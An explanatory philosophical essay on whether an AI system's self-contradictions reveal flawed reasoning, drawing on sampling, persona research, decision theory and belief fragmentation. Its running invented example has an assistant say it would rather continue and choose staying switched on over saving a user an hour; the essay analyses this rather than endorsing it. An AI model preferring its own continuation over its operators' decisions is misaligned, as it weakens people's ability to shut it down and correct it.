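# Does an AI system's self-contradiction reveal a flaw in its reasoning?

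## What counts as an inconsistency, and how a language model produces its answers

A large language model is a program trained on an enormous body of text to predict how a piece of text continues. Companies train these models further to answer questions and carry out tasks, and release them as chat assistants. An assistant writes confidently and in the first person about the world and, if asked, about itself. It also contradicts itself, sometimes within a few lines. When a person does that, we tend to suspect that they reasoned badly or never made up their mind. Neither suspicion obviously applies to a language model, because it produces words in a very different way.

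Suppose a user asks an assistant whether it minds if its operators switch it off, and it says it does not. In a separate conversation, another user asks much the same thing, and the assistant says it would rather continue. A researcher then gives it a forced choice, meaning a test question that allows only the answers A or B. The assistant picks A, which keeps it running, over B, in which its operators switch it off and a user saves an hour on a tax return.

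### Kinds of conflict

Statements or beliefs are inconsistent when they cannot all be true together. The simplest case is a pair of contradictory statements, such as "the bridge opened in 1932" and "the bridge opened in 1937". A larger set can be inconsistent even when every pair in it is consistent. For example, any two of the statements "Anna is older than Ben", "Ben is older than Carl" and "Carl is older than Anna" can be true together, but all three cannot.

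Credences, which are degrees of belief expressed as numbers from 0 to 1, can conflict without any of them being false. If a forecaster gives 0.7 to rain tomorrow and 0.5 to a dry day, the two credences add up to 1.2, but the probability axioms require exactly 1. Tomorrow's weather can't show that 0.7 was false, because a credence is not a claim about what will happen. This fault is usually called incoherence, which also covers preferences that break the axioms of decision theory. Someone who prefers tea to coffee, coffee to cocoa and cocoa to tea has cyclic preferences, and a trader could repeatedly lead them through the same cycle of swaps, charging a penny for each one (a money pump).

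A system's actions can also fail to match its words. For example, an assistant says that it never guesses, and a minute later it fills in a form with a date it has no source for. An action is not a statement, so strictly speaking the two don't contradict each other. We see a conflict only when we infer an attitude (a belief, a preference, an intention) from the action and compare it with the attitude the system stated. That inference can be wrong. In the invented case, the two answers about switching off at least look like contradictory statements, but the forced choice conflicts with the first answer only if picking A expresses a preference for going on, rather than, say, a habit of picking the first option on a list.

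It also matters how far apart the two conflicting statements are. Both can appear in a single response. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) describe a case where someone asked Claude Haiku 4.5, a model from the AI company Anthropic, whether 3 + 5 = 8. The model first concluded in its written reasoning that the equation was correct. It then began its answer by calling the equation incorrect, reversed itself in the next line and apologised for the confusion.

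They can also occur at two points in one conversation, with other text in between. In *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026) tested whether models hold on to basic commitments that people almost never give up under argument. Every commitment they tested gave way in some conversation, though some newer models resisted longer and rejected forms of pressure that had worked on earlier ones. A change of answer in mid-conversation is more ambiguous than the arithmetic case, because the text in between may contain a good reason for the change. The result is still troubling because the commitments tested were ones that ought to survive clever arguments.

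The two halves of a contradiction can also come from separate conversations, as the two answers about switching off do. Usually nothing connects one conversation with another, and we need to know what, if anything, connects these two before we can judge the contradiction.

### How the words come about

A language model works in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it computes a probability for every possible next token, $P(w_{n+1} \mid w_1 \dots w_n)$. The philosopher Goldstein illustrates this in *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational* with the fragment "long explanations of AI are", after which a model might assign 0.4 to "dull", 0.3 to "fascinating" and 0.3 to "irrelevant". The system then uses these probabilities to choose a token. Greedy selection always takes the most likely token, so it would choose "dull" every time. Sampling draws at random according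 to the probabilities, so it would choose "dull" in about four runs out of ten. Chat assistants generally sample, with settings that control how often they choose less likely tokens. The system adds the chosen token to the text, and the model computes new probabilities for the next one, repeating the process until the answer is complete.

This alone can produce the first half of the invented case. Suppose two users ask a model about being switched off in exactly the same words, and the model gives a probability of 0.6 to an answer that begins "I don't mind" and 0.4 to one that begins "I'd rather continue". The users will get conflicting answers 48% of the time (2 × 0.6 × 0.4) under sampling and never under greedy selection. The model computes the same probabilities either way, so whether the answers can conflict depends on a setting outside the model. Real models also vary in this way. *The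 Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) shows Claude Sonnet 4 responding differently to a question about disconnection in nearly every sample.

In practice, the wording of the questions differs too. A model's answer depends on its context, which is all the text it is given when it answers. This includes the whole conversation so far, which the system feeds through the model again at every turn, and often instructions from the developer that the user never sees. The context therefore differs even between two users who ask "much the same thing", and changing any part of it changes the probabilities, sometimes a lot.

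Within a conversation, the context ties each answer to the earlier ones. The ties are dense. As the model reads, it stores internal vectors for each token, and later steps look them up. Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, count 64,000 such links feeding a single prediction of Llama 3 70B, a mid-sized model from Meta, once 100 tokens have gone before. They use the figure against the philosopher Jonathan Birch, who holds that little more than the transcript connects one step of a conversation to the next. (The model computes all those vectors from the transcript, so a defender of Birch could reply that the same model, given the same text, would simply rebuild them.)

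Separate conversations have no such link. Using a model does not alter it, and a new conversation begins with an empty context unless someone supplies notes from earlier ones, as some products do. So the assistant that tells the second user it would rather continue cannot draw on what it told the first. Goldstein argues that a model will give incoherent answers if it receives each question separately, but he concedes that this barrier to coherence disappears within a single conversation, where the model can adjust each new answer to its earlier ones.

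### Who is speaking

A model that has only learned to continue text has no voice of its own. Given the opening of a novel, it will write dialogue for all the characters. In *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) concluded that a chat assistant is best understood as role-play. Text at the start of the context describes a helpful assistant, the model continues the text as such an assistant plausibly would, and the conversation keeps revising the role. A user who steers towards science fiction may end up talking to a character like the rogue computer in many films, which wants to survive. On this account, there is no underlying speaker who really holds one of the conflicting views.

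They add that the model does not settle on one character in advance, and they explain this with the game of twenty questions. A person who plays it thinks of an object and sticks to it, but on their account a model told to do the same, with nowhere to write the object down, never chooses one. It gives yes and no answers that fit its earlier ones, and at the end names an object that fits them all. If the user regenerates that last reply, the model will sometimes name a different object that fits just as well.

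It is less clear how much of this applies to today's assistants. Shanahan and colleagues wrote about base models, which have learned only to predict text, and said it was uncertain how further training would affect their metaphor. That further training, known as post-training, has since become a large part of what makes an assistant. Marks and colleagues also use the idea of characters. They propose that a model learns many personas from its training text, a persona being the character it speaks as in a given context. Post-training then selects and refines one of them, the Assistant, whose traits largely account for how the product behaves. They say they don't know how complete this account is.

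*Many Are My Names* (2026) compares the internal activity of Google's Gemma when it speaks as the Assistant, when it plays one of four role-play personas and when it writes a character in a story. The role-play personas retained a substantial part of the activity associated with the Assistant, and the story characters did not. *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (2026) describes a test in which a model took on a range of personas and the experimenters asked which pieces of text each persona would claim as its own. They concluded that a model's "self", so far as it has one, is the Assistant. If that is right, a change of role is a less plausible explanation when the ordinary assistant gives two conflicting answers than when the assistant contradicts a pirate it played at a user's request.

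By rewarding good results, developers also train many current assistants, called reasoning models, to write out a long stretch of working before they answer. The answer then continues from that working. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), recent gains in capability have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation at the time of use, and written reasoning is one form of that extra computation. It tends to make answers more accurate, but it doesn't guarantee that the answer follows from the working, as the 3 + 5 = 8 example shows. The working is also sampled text, so a chance difference early on can make two attempts at the same question proceed differently. Hägele and colleagues found that in four model families from 2025, longer reasoning was associated with a larger share of error coming from variation between attempts, even when they compared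 long and short attempts at the same question.

### Three charges

To accuse a system of a flaw in its reasoning, on the strength of a contradiction, can mean at least three different things.

A flaw can mean that something the system said is false. A genuine contradiction proves that there is such a flaw, because the two statements cannot both be true. It doesn't show which statement is false or why the system made it. Shanahan and colleagues imagine a model whose training ended before Argentina won the 2022 football World Cup, and which names France, the 2018 winners, as the reigning champions. The answer is false because the model's evidence is out of date, but the step from that evidence to the answer is sensible.

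The accusation can also be that the system had adequate grounds but something went wrong on the way from those grounds to the attitude. This is a flaw in reasoning in the strict sense, and a contradiction is neither necessary nor sufficient for it. Hägele and colleagues split a model's error into a steady part (bias) and a scattered part (variance), and define error-incoherence as variance's share of the total. A model that gives the same wrong answer in thirty attempts out of thirty scores zero on that measure and never contradicts itself, but its process may still be faulty. In the arithmetic case, the model contradicted itself even though the sum was right. Marks and colleagues attribute the reversal to a strong bias towards answering "No" to simple yes-or-no questions about arithmetic. Their best guess is that the model was trying to play both an Assistant who suspects a trick question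 and an Assistant who knows the answer. This fault was not in the calculation, and nobody could have located it from the final answer alone.

The charge may instead be that the words reflect no settled attitude, in which case the reasoning has no belief or preference to get wrong. Twenty questions is the clearest example. A model's answers can all agree with each other even though it never settled on an object, so consistency can be a poor guide. Generating the reply again can reveal this, and Shanahan and colleagues propose doing so as a general test. If a model is making things up, its repeated answers to the same context will vary widely in meaning, while a falsehood it has in effect absorbed as fact will stay much the same. Stable answers are still weak evidence of an attitude, since greedy selection would make any answer stable.

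An occasional contradiction also doesn't show that a model lacks beliefs and desires. Human preferences may sometimes be cyclic, but as Goldstein acknowledges, almost no theorist concludes from this that humans lack beliefs and desires. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) find that it is useful to describe highly capable models as having beliefs, and that the outputs of more capable models are generally easier to predict from a belief that the experimenter infers. One can accept these findings without deciding whether models have beliefs in the full human sense. In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, the philosopher Chalmers attributes quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires to the thread of a single conversation, not to the model as a whole.

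The verdict on the invented case depends on what holds the attitudes. One of the candidates Beckmann and Butlin take most seriously is the model as it runs through a single conversation. If that is the holder, two different holders have disagreed about being switched off, and neither has contradicted itself. If the holder is the Assistant persona that the model takes up in every conversation, the same speaker has given both answers, and the difference needs explaining.

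Even then, there are several possible explanations. The assistant may have a steady preference for continuing and have learned to deny it politely, in which case "I do not mind" is false but its reasoning is sound. It may have no preference at all, in which case "I would rather continue" is false and "I do not mind" is true in roughly the way it would be true of any inanimate object. Or it may weigh the question each time and do so badly, which is the only case in which the two users have found a flaw in its reasoning.

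## Statements that only seem to contradict each other

Each of these explanations applies only if the two answers about switching off really conflict, and they may not. An inconsistency is merely apparent if it disappears once we fully describe what the system said, what it was asked, or which options it chose between.

Two statements often seem to contradict each other because they use a word in different senses. An assistant might tell one user that a piece of software is free, because it costs nothing, and tell another that the same software is not free, because the licence forbids changes to the code.

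The questions can also differ, even when the wording is identical. An assistant should say yes if a healthy adult asks "Can I take ibuprofen for a headache?" and no if a woman asks it after mentioning earlier in the conversation that she is eight months pregnant. A researcher who compares only the last question and answer from each conversation will record a contradiction.

New information can also arrive between two answers. A programmer asks why a web page won't load, and the assistant says the fault is probably in the database. After the programmer pastes in an error log, the assistant says the fault is probably in the network settings. Both answers can be right, because each was based on the evidence available at the time. If the assistant had said flatly that the fault was in the database, its two statements would really contradict each other, but it still wouldn't have held both views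 at once.

An assistant can give a reason for doing something and still advise against it without contradicting itself. If a manager asks whether there is any reason to rewrite an app in a faster programming language, an assistant may say yes, because it would cut the server bill. If she then asks whether to go ahead, it may say no, because the work would take a year. Philosophers call a reason like the lower server bill pro tanto, meaning that it counts for something but other reasons can outweigh it. A test that records only the "yes" and the "no" can make these answers look contradictory.

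Some sentences an AI system writes are not assertions. An assistant that writes a flat-earther's lines for a play hasn't claimed that the earth is flat, so it doesn't contradict itself by saying in its next message that the earth is round. But if the ordinary assistant is itself a role, as Shanahan and colleagues hold, this reasoning would excuse any contradiction. It is safer to apply it only to roles that someone has visibly set up in the context.

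### Choices that change with the menu

Economists have studied a similar problem with choices. Their standard theory includes conditions that a rational person's choices should meet, whatever that person wants. One of the weakest, Chernoff's condition, is that someone who takes x and rejects y from a short menu shouldn't take y from a longer menu that includes everything on the short one.

The economist Amartya Sen (1993), in *Internal Consistency of Choice*, called the idea behind such conditions "essentially confused". He argued that nobody can tell whether a set of choices is consistent without looking at something outside the choices, such as the chooser's aims, values or norms. Take these two choices, where C gives what a person picks from each menu:

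$$C(\{x,y\}) = \{x\}, \qquad C(\{x,y,z\}) = \{y\}$$

A dinner guest who can take either nothing (x) or the last apple in the basket (y) politely takes nothing. If the basket holds a second apple (z), she can take y without being rude, and she does. Her choices break Chernoff's condition and look indecisive, but she is following the same rule of manners both times.

In another of Sen's examples, a man would rather accept a distant acquaintance's invitation to tea than stay at home. When the acquaintance also offers cocaine, he would rather stay at home. He doesn't want the cocaine, but he learns something about his host from the longer menu of options. Sen calls this the epistemic value of a menu. An assistant could behave in the same way. If it can either help a user reset a password or decline, it helps. If the user adds a third option, resetting the password and deleting the login records,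 the assistant declines altogether because the request now looks like a break-in.

Bhattacharyya, Pattanaik and Xu (2009), in *Choice, internal consistency, and rationality*, point out that the menu plays a different role in each of the two examples. One can state the guest's worry about drugs without mentioning a menu, and the menu only gives him evidence about it. The rule against taking the last apple makes no sense without a menu, because whether an apple is the last one depends on what else is in the basket.

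Bossert and Suzumura (2008), in *External Norms and Rationality of Choice*, try to reconcile Sen's examples with the standard theory. They add a list of forbidden pairs, each consisting of a menu and an option that a norm forbids people to take from it. A choice then only has to be at least as good as the other permitted options. In the apple case, the only forbidden pair is the menu {x, y} with the option y. Because y is excluded there, a single ranking that puts taking the apple above taking nothing fits both choices.

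The mathematics works, but as Bhattacharyya and colleagues argue, it doesn't answer Sen, because nobody can write the list without already knowing which norms the chooser follows. They add that people sometimes break norms. Someone who loves mangoes and hasn't eaten one for five years may well take the last mango, though he would leave the last pear.

Bhattacharyya and colleagues point out that anyone testing for consistency assumes both that the options as described match what the chooser cares about and that the chooser is consistent. A violation shows only that at least one of these assumptions is false. However carefully the tester describes the options, some unlisted concern could still explain the result, though Bhattacharyya and colleagues don't assume that there is always one.

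Sen's argument is about choices and doesn't apply to statements of fact. "The bridge opened in 1932" and "the bridge opened in 1937" conflict whatever the speaker was trying to achieve, provided the words mean the same thing both times.

### Splitting the options

If we can rescue the dinner guest by describing her options more fully, we might be able to rescue anyone. The philosopher John Broome raised this worry in *Weighing Goods* (1991) with the case of Maurice. Maurice would rather stay at home than visit Rome, because cities bore him. He would rather visit Rome than go mountaineering, because mountains frighten him. But he would rather go mountaineering than stay at home, because staying at home would then be cowardly. Writing ≻ for "is preferred to", his preferences run in a cycle:

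$$\text{Home} \succ \text{Rome} \succ \text{Mountains} \succ \text{Home}$$

This breaks transitivity, the requirement that anyone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. Yet Maurice's explanation makes sense. The usual remedy is to say that "home" stands for two different outcomes, staying at home when the alternative was Rome and staying at home when the alternative was mountaineering:

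$$\text{Home}_{\text{Rome}} \succ \text{Rome} \succ \text{Mountains} \succ \text{Home}_{\text{Mountains}}$$

Now the ranking has a top and a bottom, and the cycle is gone.

The trouble is that this works for every cycle. Filipović (2024), in *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes*, imagines an investor called Herb, who wants only the highest return. He prefers Fiat shares to Renault, Renault to Volkswagen and Volkswagen to Fiat, because he hates the thought of buying Fiat when Volkswagen is on offer and likes it when the alternative is Renault. Herb seems plainly confused, but if "Fiat when the alternative is Renault" and "Fiat when the alternative is Volkswagen" are different outcomes, his preferences are as orderly as Maurice's. Bhattacharyya and colleagues show how far this can go. If every option includes a description of the whole menu it came from, no option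 ever appears on two menus, and breaking the consistency conditions becomes logically impossible. A requirement that nobody can break doesn't require anything. (A similar move lies behind the claim that any behaviour at all maximises some utility function, meaning some assignment of numbers to outcomes that gives preferred outcomes higher numbers.)

Broome responded by restricting the splitting. He counts two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other, and he calls such a difference a justifier. If staying at home is cowardly when the alternative is mountaineering, Maurice has a justifier and his cycle disappears. Herb has no justifier, so his cycle remains. Broome also gives a version that allows any amount of splitting but requires people to be indifferent between outcomes that no justifier separates. Herb is still at fault under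 this version, because he would have to be indifferent between his two kinds of Fiat, yet his other preferences put one far above the other.

This answer requires someone to judge which differences are good enough, and no rule of consistency can settle that. Broome accepted this, and used the argument against the view, which goes back to Hume, that no preference is irrational on its own, only in combination with others. Mamou (2018) defends the Humean view in *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory*. He argues that decision theory presupposes a description that already includes everything the agent cares about, so whether the description is a good one is a question for a separate theory. But Herb cares which other shares are on offer, and Filipović objects that a description that includes this concern would make Herb's preferences count as consistent.

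The philosopher James Dreier suggested a test instead. Maurice's new ranking puts home-instead-of-Rome above Rome, and Rome above mountains, so he should also prefer home-instead-of-Rome to mountains. He can never face that choice in practice, but he can imagine it, and if he would take the mountains, his preferences are still intransitive. So the test does rule out some preferences, but Filipović points out that Herb could pass it too, by having the matching hypothetical preferences.

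Broome's restriction looks like the best of these proposals, even though it is vague about borderline cases. For example, Filipović imagines a Maurice who avoids staying at home only because he would spend the evening watching a documentary about mountains and feel silly. It is hard to say whether feeling silly is a justifier.

Many tests of language models involve much clearer cases. Suppose a model always picks whichever option comes first. If a researcher asks it to choose between tea and coffee, then between coffee and cocoa, then between cocoa and tea, its choices form a cycle. Treating "tea when listed first" and "tea when listed second" as different options would formally remove the cycle, but it is hard to think of a good reason to value tea more when it is listed first. The more natural conclusion is that the model's picks never expressed preferences between drinks.

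### How much benefit of the doubt

The principle of charity is the practice of looking for a sensible reading before accusing a speaker of an error. In *Word and Object* (1960), W. V. O. Quine advised translators that if a speaker's assertions seem startlingly false, the likely cause is a hidden difference of language. He had in mind what he called radical translation, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* describes as translating a completely unknown language with only the speakers' behaviour and surroundings to go on. Quine's student Donald Davidson strengthened the principle, arguing that we can't interpret people at all unless we assume that they are largely rational and that most of their beliefs are true.

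Davidson came to think that "charity" was the wrong word, because the principle has little to do with kindness. Suppose the speakers of an unknown language say a certain sentence whenever it rains. A translator concludes that it means "it's raining", which assumes that the speakers can usually tell when it rains. Without that assumption, the sentence could just as well mean "it's sunny", said by people who are always wrong about the weather. The translator has to work out both what people mean and what they believe from the same behaviour, and can't start without assuming something about one of them.

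That is a good argument for some charity, but it is less helpful for interpreting a chat assistant, which answers in English. We already know what "the bridge opened in 1932" means. *The limit of charity and agreement* (2008) makes a related point about Davidson, arguing that radical interpretation suits only particular cases and that the principle of charity is therefore limited in scope too. Quine's maxim also depends on a judgement of likelihood. People seldom say startlingly false things, so the translator has probably made a mistake. We can't simply assume the same of a system that called 3 + 5 = 8 incorrect and took it back in the next line.

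With enough charity, we could explain away nearly any contradiction. If an assistant says that a bridge opened in 1932 and later says 1937, perhaps the bridge opened to pedestrians in 1932 and to cars in 1937. The assistant itself will often supply such an explanation on request, but it may be inventing one to fit what it has already said, as it does when it names an object at the end of twenty questions. The story about the bridge is credible only if something else supports it, such as a record of two opening ceremonies.

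Lander University's notes on the principle of charity describe a variant, the principle of humanity, under which the interpreter tries to make the speaker as intelligible, rather than as truthful, as possible. This variant is more useful here because it allows for mistakes. If a model names France as the reigning football champions because its training ended too soon, an interpreter trying to make the answer true would have to give "reigning" an odd meaning. Under the principle of humanity, we can call the answer false and understand why the model gave it.

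Interpreters of AI systems also have evidence that Quine's translator lacked, from the system's internal workings. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) contrasts Davidson's approach with that of David Lewis, who wanted to work out a person's beliefs and desires from all the physical facts about them. Under Lewis's approach, a charitable reading can draw on a system's internal workings as well as its words.

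### Back to the off switch

If the two users typed exactly the same words into new conversations with the same hidden instructions, we can't explain the apparent contradiction by different questions, new information or a role that one of them set up. We can resolve it only by reinterpreting the answers.

An assistant that says "I don't mind" in one answer and "I would rather continue" in another may be telling the truth both times. "I don't mind" often means "I won't object", and someone who doesn't mind eating Thai food may still prefer Italian. Or the first answer may give the assistant's overall verdict, that the operators should decide, while the second gives one reason to continue, such as the users it could still help. Neither reading works if the first answer was that it had no preference at all, because "I would rather continue" states one.

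Differences between the conversations could also reconcile the answers. The first user may have been asking about the end of a chat and the second about deleting the model for good. The second user may have said that the operators planned to replace the assistant with one that gives dangerous medical advice, or may have spent an hour writing a story with it about a ship's computer. Any of these would remove the conflict, but only if the transcripts showed that it had happened. A difference in the users' names or spelling wouldn't remove it, because it gives the assistant no reason to feel differently about being switched off.

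The forced choice is harder to explain away. The assistant kept itself running even though this took an hour of a user's time. Because the format requires an overall verdict, we can't treat the answer as one reason among several. The choice is still consistent with "I won't object", because the assistant can accept someone else's decision even if it would choose differently itself. But it contradicts "I have no preference" if the assistant also cares about the user's time, since it would then have picked B.

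Sen's question about the chooser's aims matters here as well. The assistant may have picked A because staying on would let it save other users far more than an hour. A researcher could check this by telling it that an equally good assistant will take over. If it then picks B, it made its first choice for the users' sake, and that choice didn't conflict with "I don't mind".

If the assistant's two answers really meant "I have no preference" and "I have one", they contradict each other, even though sampling or learned politeness could explain why the assistant gave them.

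## When inconsistent beliefs can be reasonable

If two statements really contradict each other and the speaker believes both, there are two standard reasons to call this a fault. The first is that at least one of the beliefs must be false. The second is that in classical logic, the standard system, anything follows from a contradiction. Suppose someone believes both that a bridge opened in 1932 and that it did not. From the first belief, it follows that either the bridge opened in 1932 or Napoleon won at Waterloo, since an "or" statement is true if one of its parts is. But according to the second belief, the bridge did not open in 1932, so Napoleon won at Waterloo. The same steps would prove any other claim.

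Even so, philosophers in the 1960s described two cases in which a careful person seems to end up with inconsistent beliefs without making any mistake.

### The lottery and the preface

Henry Kyburg published the lottery paradox in 1961. A fair lottery has 1,000 tickets and one prize, so the probability that ticket 1 will lose is 0.999. Hardly any belief would be justified if that probability weren't high enough. It therefore seems reasonable to believe that ticket 1 will lose, and the same is true of every other ticket. But it is also reasonable to believe that one of the tickets will win, because the rules guarantee it, and these 1,001 beliefs cannot all be true.

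This person correctly assigns a credence of 0.999 to each ticket losing and 1 to some ticket winning, as the probability axioms require. The conflict appears only when they turn high credences into outright beliefs.

Kyburg blamed the principle that if it is reasonable to believe A and reasonable to believe B, it is reasonable to believe "A and B". The logician Makinson (2012) recounts in *Logical questions behind the lottery and preface paradoxes* that Kyburg said people who insist on this principle everywhere suffer from "conjunctivitis". The probability that every ticket in a group loses falls as the group grows, from 0.998 for two tickets to 0.99 for ten, 0.5 for 500, and zero for all 1,000.

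One could refuse to believe that ticket 1 will lose, and say only that it is very likely to. Kyburg answered that if we may believe only what is certain, we will have almost no beliefs about the world. Makinson adds the practical objection that someone who suspends judgement about every ticket may say nothing while a friend ruins himself on lottery tickets, and hope that he wins. I don't find this fully persuasive, because the odds alone are reason enough to warn him.

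Makinson himself published the preface paradox in 1965, after noticing something odd in a textbook. Its author stood behind every statement in the book, yet wrote in the preface that some errors must remain. Suppose a historian writes a book of 300 claims, has checked each one, and holds each at a credence of 0.99. If the claims are independent, so that an error in one makes an error in another neither more nor less likely, the chance that all 300 are true is

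$$0.99^{300} \approx 0.049$$

or about 5%. She should expect about three errors. She believes each of the 300 claims, and she also believes, with 95% confidence, that at least one of them is false. A chat assistant that answers 300 questions and warns that some of its answers are probably wrong is in much the same position.

The 5% figure assumes that the claims are independent. If all 300 came from one archive that is either wholly reliable or wholly forged, they would all be true or all be false. The chance that they are all true would then be 0.99, and she would have no reason to write the preface. Most books fall somewhere between full independence and full dependence. But the paradox doesn't depend on exact numbers, because Makinson's author needed only to know that long books usually contain mistakes.

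### What it costs to insist on consistency

Defenders of the conjunction principle can reply that a rational person who believes each of several claims must also believe that they are all true. On this view, the historian must either believe that her book is free of errors or stop believing some of what she wrote.

Makinson considers the writer's options. The writer can delete the apology from the preface, but then she is confident of something that has a 5% chance of being true. She can cut claims, but to be 95% sure that nothing in the book is false, she would have to cut it to five claims. Or she can keep checking, but to be 95% sure of the whole book, she would need to be about 99.98% sure of each claim, which allows one error in nearly 6,000. Makinson recommends more checking, but only for as long as the time and effort are bearable. When the writer stops, she will probably still have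 inconsistent beliefs.

He doesn't give up conjunction altogether, because without it we could hardly reason at all. He treats it as a "lossy" rule, like a method of compressing images that loses a little detail each time. The probability that a conjunction is false is never more than the sum of the probabilities that its parts are false:

$$1 - P(A \text{ and } B) \;\le\; \big(1 - P(A)\big) + \big(1 - P(B)\big)$$

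This holds whether or not the claims are independent. If the historian combines two of her claims, the probability that both are true is at least 0.98, and if she combines ten, the probability that all are true is at least 0.90. With 100 claims, the guaranteed minimum falls to zero. So she can safely use a few of her claims in an argument, but not all of them at once. This also answers the argument about Napoleon, because to reach a contradiction she would have to combine all 300 claims with the one in the preface, and the guaranteed minimum is already zero at 100.

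The same inequality explains why the number of beliefs matters. If $n$ beliefs cannot all be true, at least one must be false, so their probabilities of being false must add up to at least 1. Their average credence therefore can't exceed $1 - 1/n$. For 1,001 beliefs the limit is about 0.999, so a person can be nearly certain of every one. For three it is about 0.67, which is the average in Goldstein's example of a language model that denies A, denies B and affirms "A or B". For two it is 0.5, so nobody with coherent credences can be confident both that the bridge opened in 1932 and that it opened in 1937.

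Makinson proposes two conditions for tolerating a known inconsistency: the conflict must arise only when many beliefs are taken together, and it must be hard to remove. The historian meets both conditions, but someone who believes two different dates for one bridge meets neither, because only two beliefs conflict and the person can look up the date.

### Beliefs kept apart

People hold small sets of inconsistent beliefs, often for years. In *Logic for Equivocators* (1982), David Lewis recalls that he used to think Nassau Street in Princeton ran roughly east–west, the railway nearby ran roughly north–south, and the two were roughly parallel. By "roughly" he meant within 20 degrees. If the first two beliefs were true, the street and the railway were at least 50 degrees apart, so they couldn't be roughly parallel.

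Lewis explained that his beliefs were broken into overlapping fragments, which guided him in different situations. One fragment contained his belief about the street's direction, another contained his belief about the railway's, and both contained his belief that the street and the railway were parallel. He never believed all three together, because no fragment contained them all.

In *Fragmented Models of Belief*, Egan (2021) describes how someone with these inconsistent beliefs would behave. Asked which way is north, he points across the street when he is on Nassau Street and along the track when he is on the train. He follows one consistent map in one place and a different consistent map in the other. He does not choose directions at random or read up on unusual geometries, as he might if he thought Princeton had an impossible shape. Egan borrows the philosopher Seth Yalcin's comparison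 of a person's beliefs to an atlas.

Some logicians block the argument about Napoleon by rejecting its last step, the move from "A or B" and "not A" to B. Lewis was inclined instead to keep classical logic within each fragment and forbid only arguments that take premises from different fragments. If "the bridge opened in 1932" and "it did not" are in separate fragments, the argument cannot use both, so its conclusion about Napoleon does not follow.

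A person can also act on different fragments of their beliefs at the same time. Egan adapts a case from Robert Stalnaker in which Ron plays expert chess while sincerely giving terrible advice to the people at the next board. His moves and his advice come from different beliefs about chess. So someone whose actions don't match their words isn't necessarily lying.

Elga and Rayo (2019), in *Fragmentation and information access*, apply the idea to memory in general. An ordinary phone book and one sorted by number contain the same information, but only the second lets you quickly look up whose number you have. Similarly, their character Jack, when asked how he knows Beatrice Ogden, says at once that she is his neighbour in apartment 23-H, but he can't remember her name when asked who lives there. Elga and Rayo describe such a person with an access table, which lists the situations the person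 might face and the information they can use in each.

If every question can have its own row, such a table could explain anything, because it would only list what the person does. Herb the investor could similarly excuse any cycle of preferences by splitting his options finely enough. Elga and Rayo therefore want the situations to be broad enough to reveal a pattern. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz finds models of this kind promising but still crude.

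In an AI system's contradictions, we should look for a pattern. If an assistant always says 1932 in conversations about engineering and always says 1937 in conversations about local history, it may have a separate set of beliefs for each subject. If its answers vary at random within each subject, we have no evidence that it has either set.

### When keeping them apart is sensible

Storing beliefs separately saves effort. As Egan points out, a driver in Baltimore doesn't need what she knows about the streets of New Brunswick. She is doing well if she recalls each city's streets only when she is there, and very badly if she recalls them only when she is in the other city.

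Separation can also limit the damage from beliefs that people form by unreliable means and can't easily stop forming. If those beliefs stay in one fragment, they affect less of what the person does. Egan also imagines a student whose philosophy class has convinced her that nothing causes anything. She can't play billiards while acting on that belief, so she uses it only in seminar arguments. Perhaps she ought to doubt the class's argument instead, but until she finds the flaw in it, the arrangement is at least workable.

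A unified set of beliefs is not always better than a divided one. If the evidence strongly supports a claim, someone who believes it in some situations and suspends judgement in others does better than someone who consistently denies it.

Fragmentation becomes a defect when a task requires information from both fragments and the person doesn't combine it. In another of Egan's examples, the power fails during a film and the viewer goes upstairs to check email on a desktop computer, despite knowing that the computer needs electricity. Lewis's beliefs were harmless while he walked along Nassau Street, but they would have caused trouble if a visitor had asked him to draw a map.

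Nobody can check every belief against every other, so it would be too much to demand that people's beliefs never conflict. In *Fragmentation and logical omniscience*, Rayo and Elga propose a weaker standard: rational people must be competent at logic and must often think in ways that bring their beliefs together, but they needn't see everything that follows from what they believe.

### Is coherence a requirement in its own right?

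Philosophers disagree about what is wrong with inconsistent beliefs, when anything is. John Broome thinks that rationality requires our attitudes to fit together, whatever our reasons for each one. Niko Kolodny thinks there is no reason to be consistent as such. According to Daoust (2020), Broome is among many philosophers who are convinced that such requirements have authority over us but can't find a satisfactory argument that they do.

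Kolodny treats consistency as a by-product of responding well to reasons. Good evidence that the bridge opened in 1932 is also evidence that it didn't open in 1937, so someone who follows the evidence won't be confident of both dates and needs no extra rule against it. The preface paradox seems to favour this view, because the historian's evidence supports each of her inconsistent beliefs, and following a rule that required consistency would make her beliefs worse.

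Alex Worsnip defends coherence in *Fitting Things Together* (2021), but he doesn't equate it with logical consistency. In *What is (in)coherence?*, he counts attitudes as incoherent if it is part of their nature that anyone who holds them tends to give one up under "full transparency", meaning full, conscious awareness of having them all. He uses the word for any clash of attitudes, including intentions. Suppose you intend to tell a friend that her partner is cheating, and you believe you can only do it by calling her today. You might still not intend to call if you avoid thinking about the two together. But if you said, "I intend to tell her, I can only do it by calling today, and I have no intention of calling", people would take it as a joke.

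By this test, Lewis's beliefs about Princeton were incoherent, since he could hardly have kept all three once he considered them together. The historian can look at all her beliefs, see that they conflict and still keep them, so hers seem to pass. Worsnip leaves open whether logical consistency is a requirement of coherence.

Worsnip also has to explain what coherence is for. Kolodny observed that when we decide whether to believe something, we think about the evidence and never seem to consider whether the belief would make us coherent. Worsnip replies that coherence determines which combinations we consider in the first place. For example, we don't decide whether Brazil will win the World Cup and then decide separately whether France will. Way (2022), in a review of *Fitting Things Together*, suggests a simpler explanation. Brazil and France can't both win, and that is reason enough not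 to believe that both will. Way isn't sure how far this explanation extends, and suggests that the incoherence of a combination may itself be a reason against it.

Way's explanation seems enough for conflicts between a few factual beliefs. Worsnip's test still helps distinguish Lewis's case from the historian's, whichever side is right about where the requirement comes from.

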